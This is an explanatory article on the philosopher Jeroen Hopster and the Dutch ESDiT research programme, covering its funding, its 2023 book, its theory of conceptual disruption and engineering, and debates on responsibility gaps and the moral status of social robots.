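# Jeroen Hopster and the Dutch research programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies

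## The research programme, its introductory book and Hopster's part in them

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) is a ten-year philosophy research programme that seven Dutch institutions run together. Its members use "socially disruptive technology" to mean, roughly, a technology that stops important parts of social life from going on as before and unsettles the norms by which people judge it. Their usual examples include artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and climate engineering. Jeroen Hopster, an ethicist at Utrecht University, is a senior researcher in the programme and one of the eight editors of its 2023 introductory book.

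Ethicists of technology often ask whether a new device is compatible with a concept such as responsibility or autonomy. ESDiT's founders added that the device may also challenge the concept's meaning. They call this challenge conceptual disruption, and it may prompt people to revise the concept.

The standard example, which van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues retell in *Introduction* (2023), the opening chapter of the ESDiT book, is the mechanical ventilator. Around the middle of the twentieth century, it made possible a new kind of patient, whose breathing and heartbeat continued but who responded to nothing. A lack of behaviour and brain activity had been a typical mark of death, and a beating heart a typical mark of life. These patients had both, so doctors did not know how to classify them. The classification would affect, among other things, whether surgeons could take their organs for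 transplantation. A medical committee considered several options, including a new definition of death, weighed the ethical consequences of each, and proposed a new notion, "brain death".

The ventilator created the problem, but the committee could have responded by stretching the old concept or leaving it alone. Van de Poel and colleagues accept that people who reflect on a disrupted concept may find good reasons to keep it, or only to make it more precise. Few disputes about technology end this way, with a committee proposing a term that a profession then adopts, and some of the technologies in the book, such as methods for dimming sunlight to cool the planet, do not yet exist in working form.

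### The grant and what it was for

ESDiT began with a grant of €17.9 million from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science in August 2019. The grant came through Gravitation, a scheme supervised by the Dutch Research Council (NWO) that funds consortia to do fundamental research for ten years. No philosophy project had won a Gravitation grant before, according to the University of Twente's announcement of the award, *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research* lists the five other consortia that won in the same round. They work on the genetics of brain disorders, plant microbes, mental illness, environmental causes of disease and human-machine intelligence, and their grants ranged from €17.4 million to €20.3 million.

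Philip Brey, a professor of philosophy and ethics of technology at the University of Twente, was the main applicant. The five co-applicants were Ibo van de Poel and Sabine Roeser of Delft University of Technology, Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht University, Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente and Wijnand IJsselsteijn of Eindhoven University of Technology. Wageningen University & Research, Leiden University and the University Medical Center Utrecht also take part. Hopster, who had defended a doctoral thesis six months earlier, was not an applicant.

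Brey said the most innovative part of the plan was the idea that "technology challenges and influences our basic concepts and basic values". On this view, philosophers have to update those concepts and values before they can use them to study technology. This claim is stronger than the one in the 2023 book, where revision is only one possible outcome.

TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* states the aims more fully and adds two. Ethicists had built separate specialisms around separate technologies, such as nanoethics, robot ethics, energy ethics and neuro-ethics, and the applicants wanted methods that would work across all of them. They also wanted to collaborate with engineers and with moral and political philosophers, who had developed concepts like democracy and autonomy but often paid little attention to technology. In their proposal, they promised new analyses of core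 concepts that would transform the ethics of technology and "possibly the field of philosophy as a whole".

Sources give different dates for the programme. One Eindhoven University of Technology page, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)*, gives January 2019 to December 2028, although the ministry made the award months after that start date. The University of Twente's page, *ESDIT*, gives September 2021 to August 2025. The programme's own description, which its members reuse in job advertisements, gives January 2020 to December 2029, as does Delft's entry. Twente's hiring is also consistent with these dates, since the university was still recruiting a postdoctoral researcher for ESDiT in April 2026, eight months after the end date on its own page.

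The same description appears in Eindhoven University of Technology's *Postdoc in Ethics of Technology*, a vacancy from that month. According to the vacancy, matching funds from the participating institutions bring the programme's total budget to €27 million, and the consortium has more than 130 researchers. The original plan had four research lines, three on human beings, nature and society and a fourth to combine the results; there are now nine. The Eindhoven postdoc will spend three years from September 2026 working out what counts as success for an ethical method when the technology under study disrupts the concepts in use. The programme was still recruiting for this question in its seventh year, which suggests that the general methods of the 2019 plan remain unfinished. ESDiT scheduled a joint conference with 4TU.Ethics, the shared ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, for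 November 2026 in Wageningen, with conceptual disruption as one of six tracks.

There is little independent assessment of all this. Consortia from the first Gravitation round, in 2012, had a midterm evaluation four years later. According to one of them, the Consortium on Individual Development, each consortium wrote a report on itself and presented its work to an NWO committee, whose appraisal then went to the minister. No comparable review of ESDiT appears to be public. The research firm Dialogic evaluated the whole Gravitation scheme for NWO in *Evaluation of the Gravity Programme* (2024). It rated the scientific quality of the consortia's work positively but found that NWO could be clearer about what it expects of them. The scheme has funded 38 consortia across the sciences, so these findings are weak evidence about any one of them.

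### Hopster's route into the programme

Hopster came to technology from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are objectively true. Hopster's doctorate at Utrecht was part of an NWO programme called "Evolutionary Ethics" and included a visiting fellowship at Harvard, according to the short autobiography in 4TU.Ethics' *Jeroen Hopster*. The dissertation, *Moral Objectivity: Origins and Foundations*, dealt with evolutionary debunking arguments. Roughly, the argument is that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true, so we have little reason to think that they match moral facts independent of what anyone believes. Hopster also argued in the thesis that historical data are important to this debate and examined what psychological experiments can contribute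 to it, according to Hopster's summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers.

Hopster then held a fellowship at the University of Graz in Austria, working on climate uncertainty and the precautionary principle (roughly, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm even before they are certain it will happen). Between Graz and Utrecht, Hopster was at Twente, Brey's university. Short biographies tend to leave this out, but the programme of an online ESDiT workshop in spring 2022, *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2022), lists Hopster there. Hopster's connection to ESDiT predates the workshop, since the Gravitation grant funded Hopster's *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (2021), the article that supplied much of the book's vocabulary for social disruption.

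Hopster's own remarks suggest that an interest in how moral thinking changes under pressure from circumstances connects his work on moral objectivity, climate risk and disruptive technology. In the Utrecht University interview *Philosopher Jeroen Hopster*, he cites the American philosopher John Dewey's view that moral ideas grow out of the conditions of human life, and says that new challenges in society largely drive philosophy too. Someone who holds that view has an obvious reason to study technology, because it changes those conditions quickly.

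Hopster is now an assistant professor at Utrecht's Ethics Institute and works on both ESDiT and a separate project, "Lost in Transition" (2024–2028), on the winners and losers of climate policy. A typical question in the latter is whether society owes compensation to a farmer who invested in expansion while government policy encouraged it, and then saw the policy change.

Brey is ESDiT's programme leader, and Roeser was vice leader in 2024, according to AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, a vacancy from that year. Hopster's coordinating roles are smaller and almost all concern concepts. Hopster organised the 2022 workshop with Guido Löhr, a philosopher then at Eindhoven, and coordinated the consortium's second PhD school with Adam Henschke of Twente. 4TU.Ethics' *LC6 Conceptual Engineering, Social Disruption, and Technology* announced the school for February 2026 in Utrecht.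 Its theme was conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment, revision, replacement or creation of concepts. Hopster also won funding from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences for a meeting in January 2026 for psychologists, historians, linguists and others to discuss how concepts change.

Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren proposed a new definition of socially disruptive technologies in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (2026), five years after Hopster's first attempt.

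### The book and who wrote which part

Open Book Publishers released the programme's introductory book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, on 5 September 2023, free to read online. Thirty-two people wrote its six chapters. Seven of its eight editors come from the consortium's universities: van de Poel, Behnam Taebi and Elena Ziliotti from Delft, Julia Hermann and Dominic Lenzi from Twente, Lily Frank from Eindhoven and Hopster from Utrecht. The eighth, Sven Nyholm, is a professor in Munich.

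The first chapter introduces social and conceptual disruption. The next four each cover one technology: social media, social robots, climate engineering and artificial wombs. Each starts with the technology's effects on people, society and nature, then covers how it challenges our understanding of those things, and then which ethical concepts are at stake and whether they need revision. These concepts include democracy and the public sphere for social media; responsibility and the line between the natural and the artificial for climate engineering; and motherhood and birth for artificial wombs. The chapter on robots is largely about who or what can count as a moral agent or a moral patient (a being whose treatment matters for its own sake).

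Chapter 6, *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (2023), returns to theory. Hopster, Brey and colleagues sort conceptual disruptions into gaps, overlaps and misalignments, and recommend conceptual engineering as a response. They write that drawing scholarly attention to conceptual disruption is an "explicit ambition" of ESDiT because the topic was neglected until recently. Social and conceptual disruption can each occur without the other, and they add that social disruption remains just as much a part of the programme.

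Utrecht University, Hopster's home institution, credits the book to "Jeroen Hopster et al." in its notice. This is understandable but misleading, because Van de Poel is the first-named editor and the lead author of the opening chapter. Hopster co-wrote only the first and last chapters, not the four on particular technologies. Both of his chapters open with a fairly exact note on who did what.

| Section | Subject | Who wrote the first version |
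|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | How technologies change life and thought | Stefan Buijsman |
| 1.2 | Impacts of technology and social disruption | Jeroen Hopster |
| 1.3 | Conceptual disruption | Guido Löhr, with contributions from Hopster and examples from Philip Brey |
| 1.4 | Intercultural outlook | Elena Ziliotti |
| 1.5 | A wider research agenda for the ethics of technology | Ibo van de Poel |
| 6.1 | Introduction to the final chapter | Samuela Marchiori |
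| 6.2 | Types of conceptual disruption | Guido Löhr |
| 6.3 | Mechanisms of disruption and modes of conceptual change | Guido Löhr |
| 6.4 | Conceptual engineering | Kevin Scharp |
| 6.5 | What follows for the ethics of technology | Philip Brey |

Hopster's individual contribution is clearest in section 1.2, which contains the book's definition of social disruption and the term "deep disruption", taken from his 2021 article. The term refers to disruption that affects values, core concepts, norms, institutions or human capabilities as well as markets.

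Credit for Chapter 6 is harder to divide. Hopster was its lead author, set out its structure, coordinated the contributors and did the final editing, but he drafted none of its five sections. Michael Klenk and Björn Lundgren commented on and revised the text, and all seven authors approved the result. An editor with that much control can change an argument considerably, but the note does not record how much the final text differs from the first drafts. The threefold classification, for example, belongs to both Hopster and Löhr, because Löhr drafted the section that presents it and that section credits a paper the two wrote together.

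## The case that technology disrupts societies and concepts

"Disruptive technology" began as a business term. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, popularised it in the 1990s with a theory of how newcomers overtake successful companies. An established company keeps improving the features its customers already value. A newcomer sells a product that those customers consider worse but that is cheaper, smaller or easier to use, and finds buyers at the edge of the market. The product then improves until customers in the main market buy it too. Christensen's favourite example was the small floppy disk. He denied that Uber had disrupted the taxi business, because Uber offered much the same service as a taxi.

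Hopster thought this too narrow. In ordinary English, to disrupt something is to stop it from going on as usual, and people who call a technology disruptive often mean that it disrupts friendship, politics or daily routine. In *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, Hopster asked how to define this broader kind of disruption, how it relates to the terms "disruptor" and "disruptiveness", and how to judge whether one technology is more disruptive than another.

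### Disruption beyond markets

Hopster defines social disruption as the breakdown of a stable arrangement, such as a norm, an institution, a practice or a concept. The floppy disk disrupted an industry, but it did not change political structures or the meaning of any important word. Deep disruption affects such structures and meanings. One of Hopster's examples is "de-extinction", the attempt to bring back lost species, which challenges the distinction between surviving and extinct.

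The contraceptive pill shows how far such effects can spread. Van de Poel and colleagues write that the share of women studying law and medicine rose sharply soon after unmarried women gained access to the pill, and that people began to marry later, including those who did not use it. They acknowledge that other social factors also contributed. The theory allows for this because it does not require a technology to be the only cause. The disruptor, meaning whatever sets off the disruption, is usually a technology together with the institutions and habits around it.

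Something other than a technology can also disrupt a society. In the Covid-19 pandemic the disruptor was a virus, and technologies such as vaccines and video calls were part of the response. A technology can also be disrupted itself, as when a newer one makes it obsolete. The size of a technical change does not always match the size of its effect on society. Hopster borrows two examples from earlier research: airliners changed society a great deal through a series of small technical improvements, while anti-lock brakes were a radical change for car makers that drivers barely noticed.

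Hopster uses "disruption" for what a technology has done and "disruptiveness" for what it could do. The second term lets ethicists study possible future effects as well as past ones. To do this they have to rely on forecasts, which Hopster accepts may exaggerate the potential of some technologies and overlook that of others.

He also distinguishes disruption from transformation and revolution. A transformation alters the basic structure of a society and may be slow, whereas a disruption is usually fast and leaves people unsure what will replace the old arrangement. A revolution is deliberate. None of the three terms implies that the change is good or bad.

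Green energy is harder to classify. Solar panels and wind turbines keep society as it is in one respect, because they let people continue to use a lot of energy, but they also end a reliance on fossil fuels that goes back to the Industrial Revolution. Hopster concludes that a technology is disruptive relative to a particular status quo, and that it qualifies if it upsets at least one important one. By contrast, he calls wastewater treatment a "socially sustaining technology", because modern life depends on it but it no longer changes much. Hopster's definition accounts for green energy, but it depends heavily on the word "important". Almost any invention upsets some arrangement, and people will disagree about which arrangements matter.

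Hopster proposed seven criteria for comparing technologies, which he developed with Julia Hermann. They include the depth, speed and reversibility of a technology's effects. A technology can be disruptive without meeting all of them, and there is no cut-off score, so the criteria can be used to rank technologies but not to decide which ones count as socially disruptive. Anderson and colleagues proposed a definition for that purpose in 2026. It is meant to identify the technologies that need ethical analysis specifically because they are disruptive. Their examples include deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control. They also want ethicists to consider the difficulties people face during a disruption as well as its eventual outcome.

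### Overlaps, gaps and misalignments

The three types of conceptual disruption in the ESDiT book differ in what goes wrong when people apply their existing concepts to something new.

In a conceptual overlap, two or more concepts seem to apply to the same thing and it is unclear which to use. In everyday Western thought, for example, natural things are healthy but wild and dangerous, while artificial things are safer but may be less healthy, and people are responsible for them. Yet people planted or restored most of today's forests, and a genetically modified tomato seems both natural and artificial. The overlap is a problem only when the two concepts lead to different answers to a practical question, such as whether anyone is responsible for the state of a forest. Van de Poel and colleagues suggest that the distinction may no longer be useful. The overlap is not new, since selective breeding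 is thousands of years old, but genetic engineering and plans to cool the climate make it harder to ignore.

A conceptual gap occurs when no existing concept is adequate. Suppose a foetus develops in an artificial womb for forty weeks and doctors then take it out. Hopster and colleagues think that "birth", the word people would probably use, does not quite fit, because giving birth involves two living beings and this procedure involves only one. They suggest that a new concept might help. They do not call the case a gap, though it fits their definition. A sceptic could reply that "birth" already covers caesarean sections and could be extended to this procedure too. Whether that would be enough depends on what people need the concept for. If a law gives a child certain rights from birth, for instance, it has to be clear whether removal from an artificial womb counts.

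A conceptual misalignment is harder to notice, because people go on using the concept without difficulty even though its use conflicts with values they would endorse if they thought about it. The book's main example involves two concepts from democratic theory: the demos, the group of people who govern themselves in a democracy, and the public sphere, where they debate what to do. The two are supposed to go together, so that the people who shape the political agenda are the people who have to live under the result. Social media give citizens and non-citizens equal access to the online debates that shape the agenda, and Hopster and colleagues argue that this has broken the connection. Van de Poel and colleagues add that the break is easier to see in many African countries, where political debate takes place on foreign-owned platforms that national institutions have little control over.

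Misalignment is the type most open to dispute, because identifying it requires a judgement about values as well as language. Someone who thinks foreigners affected by a country's decisions should have a say in them might welcome the change and see no misalignment.

Any of these problems can spread from one concept to others. Reproductive technologies put pressure on "birth", but also on "mother", "father", "parent" and "personhood", and a change to one may force changes to the rest.

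### Whose concepts, and how they change

The same event can disrupt concepts in one culture but not in another. Giving legal rights to a river considerably challenges the traditional Western idea of a legal person. According to Hopster and colleagues, it poses much less of a challenge to Māori thought, which gives more weight to relationships between people and their environment. One of their examples is the Māori concept of *rāhui*, a temporary restriction on human activity in response to a threat of serious harm.

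Contact between cultures can also disrupt concepts without any new technology. In Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, the moral community includes ancestors and people not yet born. Hopster and colleagues quote the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who wrote that the Western debate over whether the unborn have rights would leave any traditional African "nonplussed". When philosophers from the two traditions meet, both have reason to reconsider ideas they had taken for granted.

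The claim that a technology disrupts the concept of nature is therefore incomplete until someone says whose concept it is. This makes the theory more accurate but harder to test, because members of a culture disagree, and Hopster and colleagues leave open how to draw the boundaries of a community's conceptual scheme. They suggest that researchers could analyse large collections of text for changes in meaning, but this would track words more directly than concepts.

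Concepts can also change without disruption. People now speak of "digital well-being", "cybersecurity" and "genetic privacy". Each phrase applies an old concept to a new area and may slightly change its meaning, but nobody had to work out what to call things. Hopster and colleagues call this silent conceptual change. Showing that a technology disrupted a concept therefore requires evidence that the old concept had stopped working well, as well as a shift in meaning after the technology arrived.

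### Redesigning a concept

Hopster and colleagues illustrate conceptual engineering with the word "planet". Until the late twentieth century, astronomers and the public assumed that the sun had only a few planets. Better instruments then revealed many objects of about Pluto's size in the Kuiper belt, a region beyond Neptune, and astronomers expected to find hundreds or even thousands of them. In this first stage of the process, the discoveries challenged the concept, because if those objects were planets, there were far more planets than it seemed to allow.

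The second stage is deciding what to do. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) could have accepted that there were hundreds of planets, but then being a planet would no longer have been special. Instead, it redefined the word to exclude the Kuiper belt objects, including Pluto. The third stage is getting people to adopt the new meaning, and the public uproar over Pluto showed that they may resist.

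Hopster and colleagues note that the second stage raises the question of whether it is fair for experts to make such decisions alone. There was at least an obvious body to decide the meaning of "planet", but no organisation has similar authority over "nature" or "birth". The example therefore makes conceptual engineering look easier than it would be for most of the concepts in the book.

Philosophers also differ on what makes one concept better than another. The American philosopher Sally Haslanger judges concepts partly by their social effects, and has argued for replacing "mother" and "father" with "parent" to promote gender equality. Others ask how well a concept performs its function, but they disagree about what functions concepts have and whether any can be stated precisely. Hopster and colleagues assume only that concepts do something useful and can come to do it better or worse.

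The best-known objection to this kind of work comes from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. Rudolf Carnap wanted philosophers to replace vague everyday terms with exact scientific ones, and Strawson replied that this merely changes the subject. For example, if people are puzzled by a question about freedom and a philosopher redefines "freedom", the philosopher can answer the question in the new sense of the word, but the original puzzle remains.

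Hopster and colleagues accept that the IAU changed the subject when it redefined "planet". The word now refers to something slightly different, since Pluto was a planet only in the old sense. They think the redefinition was still worthwhile, because the new category is more useful to science and solving a problem sometimes requires changing the subject.

This reply is convincing for planets, because astronomers wanted a good way to classify objects and had no separate question about what "planet" had meant all along. It is less convincing for moral concepts. Suppose people ask whether a foetus in an artificial womb deserves the same protection as a newborn baby. A new definition of "birth" might make the law clearer, but it would not settle what the foetus is owed. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, argues that some projects to improve concepts need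 to keep the same subject matter, and looks for a way to do so. The chapter's reply does not help such projects, because it gives up sameness of subject matter.

### Improving concepts or keeping them working

Philosophers usually describe conceptual engineering as amelioration, an attempt to improve defective concepts. In *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, Hopster and Löhr (2023) argue that this description does not fit many cases involving technology. In these cases, a concept often works well enough until circumstances change, and people want to keep it from getting worse. Hopster and Löhr call this conceptual adaptation and compare it to sharpening a knife that has lost its edge. According to their contribution note, Hopster contributed the idea of adaptation and Löhr the contrast with amelioration.

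The argument depends on which moments one compares. Doctors had no use for the concept of brain death before the mechanical ventilator. Introducing the concept reduced the confusion that the ventilator had caused, but it did not obviously improve on the situation before the ventilator. Adaptation may also mean defending a concept's existing meaning, and Hopster and Löhr count this "conceptual preservation" as a form of conceptual engineering.

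Hopster and Löhr largely grant the objection that preventing a decline is a kind of improvement, and say that the aims of amelioration and adaptation can overlap. The two still differ in what prompts the work and what counts as success. People who ameliorate a concept object to it as it stands and want a better one. Adaptation is a response to an outside change, and its aim is to keep the whole set of related concepts working.

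This describes much work in the ethics of technology well, but it is less useful as advice, because keeping a concept's function intact is worthwhile only if the function was worth having. The final section of Chapter 6 gives the example of "purity" and "chastity", which many people abandoned in the 1960s as contraceptives became available and societies grew more secular and individualistic. On a narrow view of adaptation, people should have looked for a way to keep those concepts working. Hopster and colleagues present replacing these concepts with others, such as trust and respect, as an improvement, which is closer to amelioration. Van de Poel (2025) treats adapting and repairing concepts as one possible aim, alongside improving them, inventing new ones and getting rid of old ones.

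Hopster and Löhr took the terms "gap" and "overlap" from Crootof and Ard, who had applied them to law, and added "misalignment" themselves. They do not consider these three types a complete list, and mention "conceptual appropriation" as a possible fourth.

### Objections to the definitions

People may disagree about whether a case involves a missing concept (a gap) or two competing concepts (an overlap). A planted forest could be both natural and artificial, or it could be a third kind of thing for which there is no good word. Hopster and colleagues admit this and expect some disagreements to remain. That is reasonable if the types are only meant to start a discussion, but it is a more serious weakness if they are meant to guide a response, because a gap seems to need a new concept and an overlap a choice between old ones.

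Two of the chapter's seven authors have since offered a better answer, that the problems may occur one after the other. In the "planet" case, the belief that planets are few first conflicted with the discovery of many similar objects. The IAU removed the conflict by redefining the word, but this left Pluto and objects like it without a name, and "dwarf planet" filled the gap. People who disagree over whether the case is an overlap or a gap may therefore be describing different moments in it.

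Another objection is that a concept must have been settled before anything can disrupt it, and many important concepts never were. Philosophers have always argued about what is natural or what it is to be human. Hopster and colleagues also warn against assuming that everyone once shared a single clear concept, but they say a technology can still force people to be more precise. For example, it may never have been clear where the inside of the body ends, but an artificial womb would make the question urgent, because someone would have to decide whether switching it off violates a person's bodily integrity.

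This answers the objection that the theory wrongly assumes that everyone once agreed. But it also stretches the definition of disruption, which Van de Poel and colleagues describe as a state in which business as usual cannot continue. Here there was no usual way of applying the concept. In such a case, the technology disrupts people's ability to get by without a precise answer, which is a real but different effect.

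Löhr raised a further problem in the title of *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023). The American philosopher John Rawls drew this distinction when he held that people can share the concept of justice but have different conceptions of it, meaning views of what justice requires. If technology changes only conceptions, the basic concepts stay in place and the theory's claims are less dramatic than they sound.

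Hopster and colleagues concede that some of the book's cases are of this kind, including the public sphere. Social media have made it hard to say where the public sphere is and have led to competing conceptions of it, but the concept itself may be adequate. Hopster and colleagues reply that a challenge to a conception can also count as a conceptual disruption, as long as nobody confuses it with a challenge to the concept. This keeps the theory consistent, since a disruption does not have to end in a new concept. But the public sphere is also their main example of misalignment, and they give no test for telling the two kinds of challenge apart. Without one, it is hard to know how many of the book's examples support the stronger claim that technology disrupts concepts themselves.

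The two authors who described the sequence in the "planet" case also reject the chapter's definition of conceptual disruption as a challenge to a concept's meaning. They point to planets outside the solar system. Astronomers had defined planets as bodies that orbit the sun, so they knew these new objects were not planets in that sense. The meaning of "planet" was clear, but there was still a gap, which the word "exoplanet" filled. The two authors therefore define disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a group of concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. They also prefer "conflict" to "overlap", because concepts can overlap harmlessly, as "brown" and "dog" do when a dog is brown.

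The exoplanet example is a good objection to the short version of the chapter's definition, but it is less damaging to the full version, where Hopster and colleagues add that the challenge may be to a conceptual scheme as a whole. Van de Poel and colleagues had already said that an overlap between compatible concepts may be harmless, so "conflict" is a clearer name for much the same idea. The rival definition handles gaps more simply, because a set of concepts can fail to function normally even when every concept in it is clear. However, it needs an account of how a concept normally functions, and for concepts that people have always disputed, such as nature, that may be as hard to establish as a settled meaning.

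## What the book and Hopster's later papers say about artificial intelligence

The ESDiT book has no chapter on artificial intelligence. The subject comes up mainly in the opening chapter, in an example about drones and self-driving cars, and in the chapter on social robots. Hopster discusses AI more fully in separate papers, the first published in the same year as the book.

### Who answers for an autonomous machine

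Suppose an army programs a drone to choose its own targets, and the drone mistakes a civilian building for a military one. People are normally considered responsible only for what they control, and neither the commander nor the designers controlled this decision. The drone is not responsible either, because it is not aware of what it is doing. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Van de Poel and colleagues suggest that the responsibility gap is a conceptual misalignment, despite its name. "Responsibility" and "control" apply to the case without difficulty, but together they imply that nobody is to blame, and many people think somebody should be. One solution, from the philosopher John Danaher, is to accept that responsibility gaps are not always bad. Another is a new notion, "meaningful human control", meant to keep autonomous systems under enough human control for people to remain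 responsible for them.

This new notion could require engineers to build drones that a commander can actually direct or stop, or it could only be a new definition. A new definition alone could make the commander responsible for an attack that nobody in that position could have prevented. Only the requirement closes the gap fairly, by changing the machine as well as the concept.

### Robots that people treat as human

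*Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) discusses machines designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. They range from Paro, a robot seal that some people find soothing, to Sophia, a humanoid robot that appeared on American television and became an honorary citizen of Saudi Arabia. Chatbots have no bodies but raise many of the same questions, because people respond to them as they would to someone talking.

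Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. Its critics consider it a plain mistake about what a robot is. Many designers find it useful and encourage it by giving robots facial expressions and apparent personalities.

Part of the disagreement is about deception. Some ethicists hold that people have a duty to see the world as it is, and that it is wrong to let them believe a robot is alive. Others reply that nobody objects to a child's cuddly toy on these grounds, and that baby dolls can help people with dementia remember a time when they cared for someone. Danaher thinks a robot that seems to have an ability it lacks, such as affection, is not necessarily a problem. He worries much more about a robot that hides an ability it has, for example by secretly recording conversations.

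A robot can cause trouble by taking over a human role even if it deceives nobody. Nyholm and co-authors imagine a care robot that gives an elderly woman bad advice about what to wear for the weather. She falls ill, and the company denies all blame, citing its small print. This creates a responsibility gap in a home rather than in a war. They suggest either rethinking responsibility so that it covers artificial agents or keeping robots out of roles in which people expect someone to answer for mistakes.

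### Whether a robot can be a moral patient

Philosophers also disagree about whether people can owe anything to the robot itself. Many think this depends on the robot's properties. On the most demanding version of this view, a robot deserves moral consideration only if it really has a property such as sentience, the ability to feel. Most philosophers in this debate doubt that any current robot has such a property, though some think a future one could.

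Danaher argues for a lower standard, that people should treat a robot as a being with moral status if it consistently behaves like one, whatever is going on inside it. Carissa Véliz replies that such machines are "moral zombies", without consciousness or feelings. Robert Sparrow is interested in what a robot represents. He thinks kicking a robot dog reflects badly on a person, but being kind to one does not reflect well on them.

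Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the search for properties altogether. On their relational view, what matters is how people relate to robots and whether people welcome them into the moral community. Vincent Müller thinks this is deeply misguided. He says that someone who damages a robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot, any more than they could wrong a pencil or a toaster.

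Danaher's test has the advantage that people already judge one another by behaviour, since they cannot inspect each other's minds. But a machine trained on human writing may produce signs of feeling just because they are common in that writing, so its behaviour is weaker evidence than an animal's. The relational view's weakness is that a being that can suffer would have no moral status if nobody accepted it, and societies have often been wrong about whom to accept.

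The chapter discusses opposing arguments about robots based on Ubuntu, a tradition in which people become persons through other persons. Christopher Wareham concludes that a robot could become a person in the same way, if people treated it as one. Cindy Friedman, one of the chapter's co-authors, warns that people would have fewer chances to become morally better if robots crowded out human company. To become "fully human" in the Ubuntu sense, a person has to develop traits such as solidarity in relationships where each side depends on the other, and Friedman thinks a robot cannot fully take part in such a relationship.

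### Three diagnoses of the same robot

In the closing chapter, Hopster and colleagues use social robots to illustrate all three types of conceptual disruption. Robots create an overlap between the concepts "alive" and "lifeless", because a robot can seem alive even to people who know that it is not. They also expose a gap in concepts of moral status, because an intelligent machine is not much like the standard moral agent, a reflective human being, or the standard moral patient, a sentient animal. Hopster and colleagues suggest that philosophers may need a new notion, such as relational status, or a scale with several degrees of status.

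They illustrate misalignment with a warning from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that treating robots as human "could seriously disrupt our ability to govern, as well as our economy". People could easily extend the concept of a moral patient to robots, but on reflection they might reject the consequences.

The overlap is the least convincing of these. Someone who knows that a robot is not alive seems to have no decision to make about which word to use, just as someone who knows that a stick is straight has none when it looks bent in water. Nyholm and co-authors cite the Japanese owners who held funerals for their AIBO robot dogs after Sony stopped updating the older models. The funerals show strong attachment, but they are poor evidence of a disrupted concept. Hopster and colleagues say that robots would disrupt little in a community that already ascribes agency to artefacts, and the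 chapter on robots links Japan's acceptance of them partly to animism, the belief that objects can have spirits.

The gap and the misalignment are hard to reconcile. Anyone who sees a gap must think that intelligent machines may deserve some moral status, but Bryson thinks it would be a mistake to give them any. Hopster and colleagues present both diagnoses as possible interpretations and do not choose between them. The typology cannot answer the moral question, because choosing a diagnosis already requires an answer to it.

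The chapter on robots gives moderate practical advice. Its ten authors together would let research continue with care, and they suggest, for instance, that robots come with warnings about what they can and cannot do. Bryson, by contrast, wants people to build only robots to which they would owe nothing, and Nyholm had earlier recommended avoiding humanoid robots unless they bring a clear benefit, for example in therapy.

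### What has changed since 2023

When the book appeared, ChatGPT was less than a year old. Nyholm and his co-authors mention it alongside LaMDA, a language model that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had declared a sentient person. They write that such systems only simulate conversation by computing which words are likely to come next, whereas a human speaker has plans and can make commitments.

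By late 2026, this contrast is harder to draw from behaviour. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* that OpenAI's personal agents can send email and buy things through a user's accounts. The chapter also predicted that social robots and language models would converge. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) found that the best general-purpose model succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated humanoid.

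The dispute about moral patients has also reached company policy. The AI developer Anthropic now bans extreme and needless cruelty towards its models, although it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, objects that models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (TechSpot, December 2026). Like Bryson, he fears what would happen to human governance of machines. Neither the ban nor the new abilities shows that any model is conscious, so the philosophical positions have changed little.

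The book contains little about control in Suleyman's sense. Nyholm and his co-authors warn in passing that people might develop technologies "that we lose control over", and refer readers to a separate article by Nyholm. The opening chapter, the robot chapter and the closing chapter do not discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The drone example is about whom to blame when a machine acts on its own, not whether anyone could stop it.

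### The technology triad

*The technology triad* (2023), which Hopster wrote with Matthijs Maas, a researcher on technology law, deals with AI more directly. Hopster and Maas distinguish first-order problems, which people can solve with existing norms, from second-order problems, which put the norms themselves in doubt. For example, applying the laws of war to an autonomous weapon is a first-order problem, but it becomes a second-order problem if responsibility gaps mean that those laws no longer make sense for such a weapon.

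Ethicists study how technology and values shape each other, and legal scholars do the same for technology and law. Hopster and Maas argue that each group overlooks effects that pass through the other's field. Their "triad" therefore connects technology, values and law. To use it, a researcher picks a technology that has unsettled ethical or legal norms and compares what the two fields have said about it. The researcher then looks for indirect effects and for remedies that one field could borrow from the other.

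Their historical example is privacy. Digital technology made it difficult to keep personal information secret, and someone who looked only at technology and values might have expected privacy to continue losing importance. The European Union responded in 2016 by adopting its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Hopster and Maas think this law helped to preserve privacy by changing its meaning from secrecy to the appropriate flow of information.

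This is plausible, but they give no evidence that the GDPR caused the change. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had defended the idea of appropriate flow in a book seven years earlier, so lawmakers may have taken up a view that was already spreading. Because the triad allows for influence in every direction, it helps researchers decide where to look for effects but does little to show which ones occurred.

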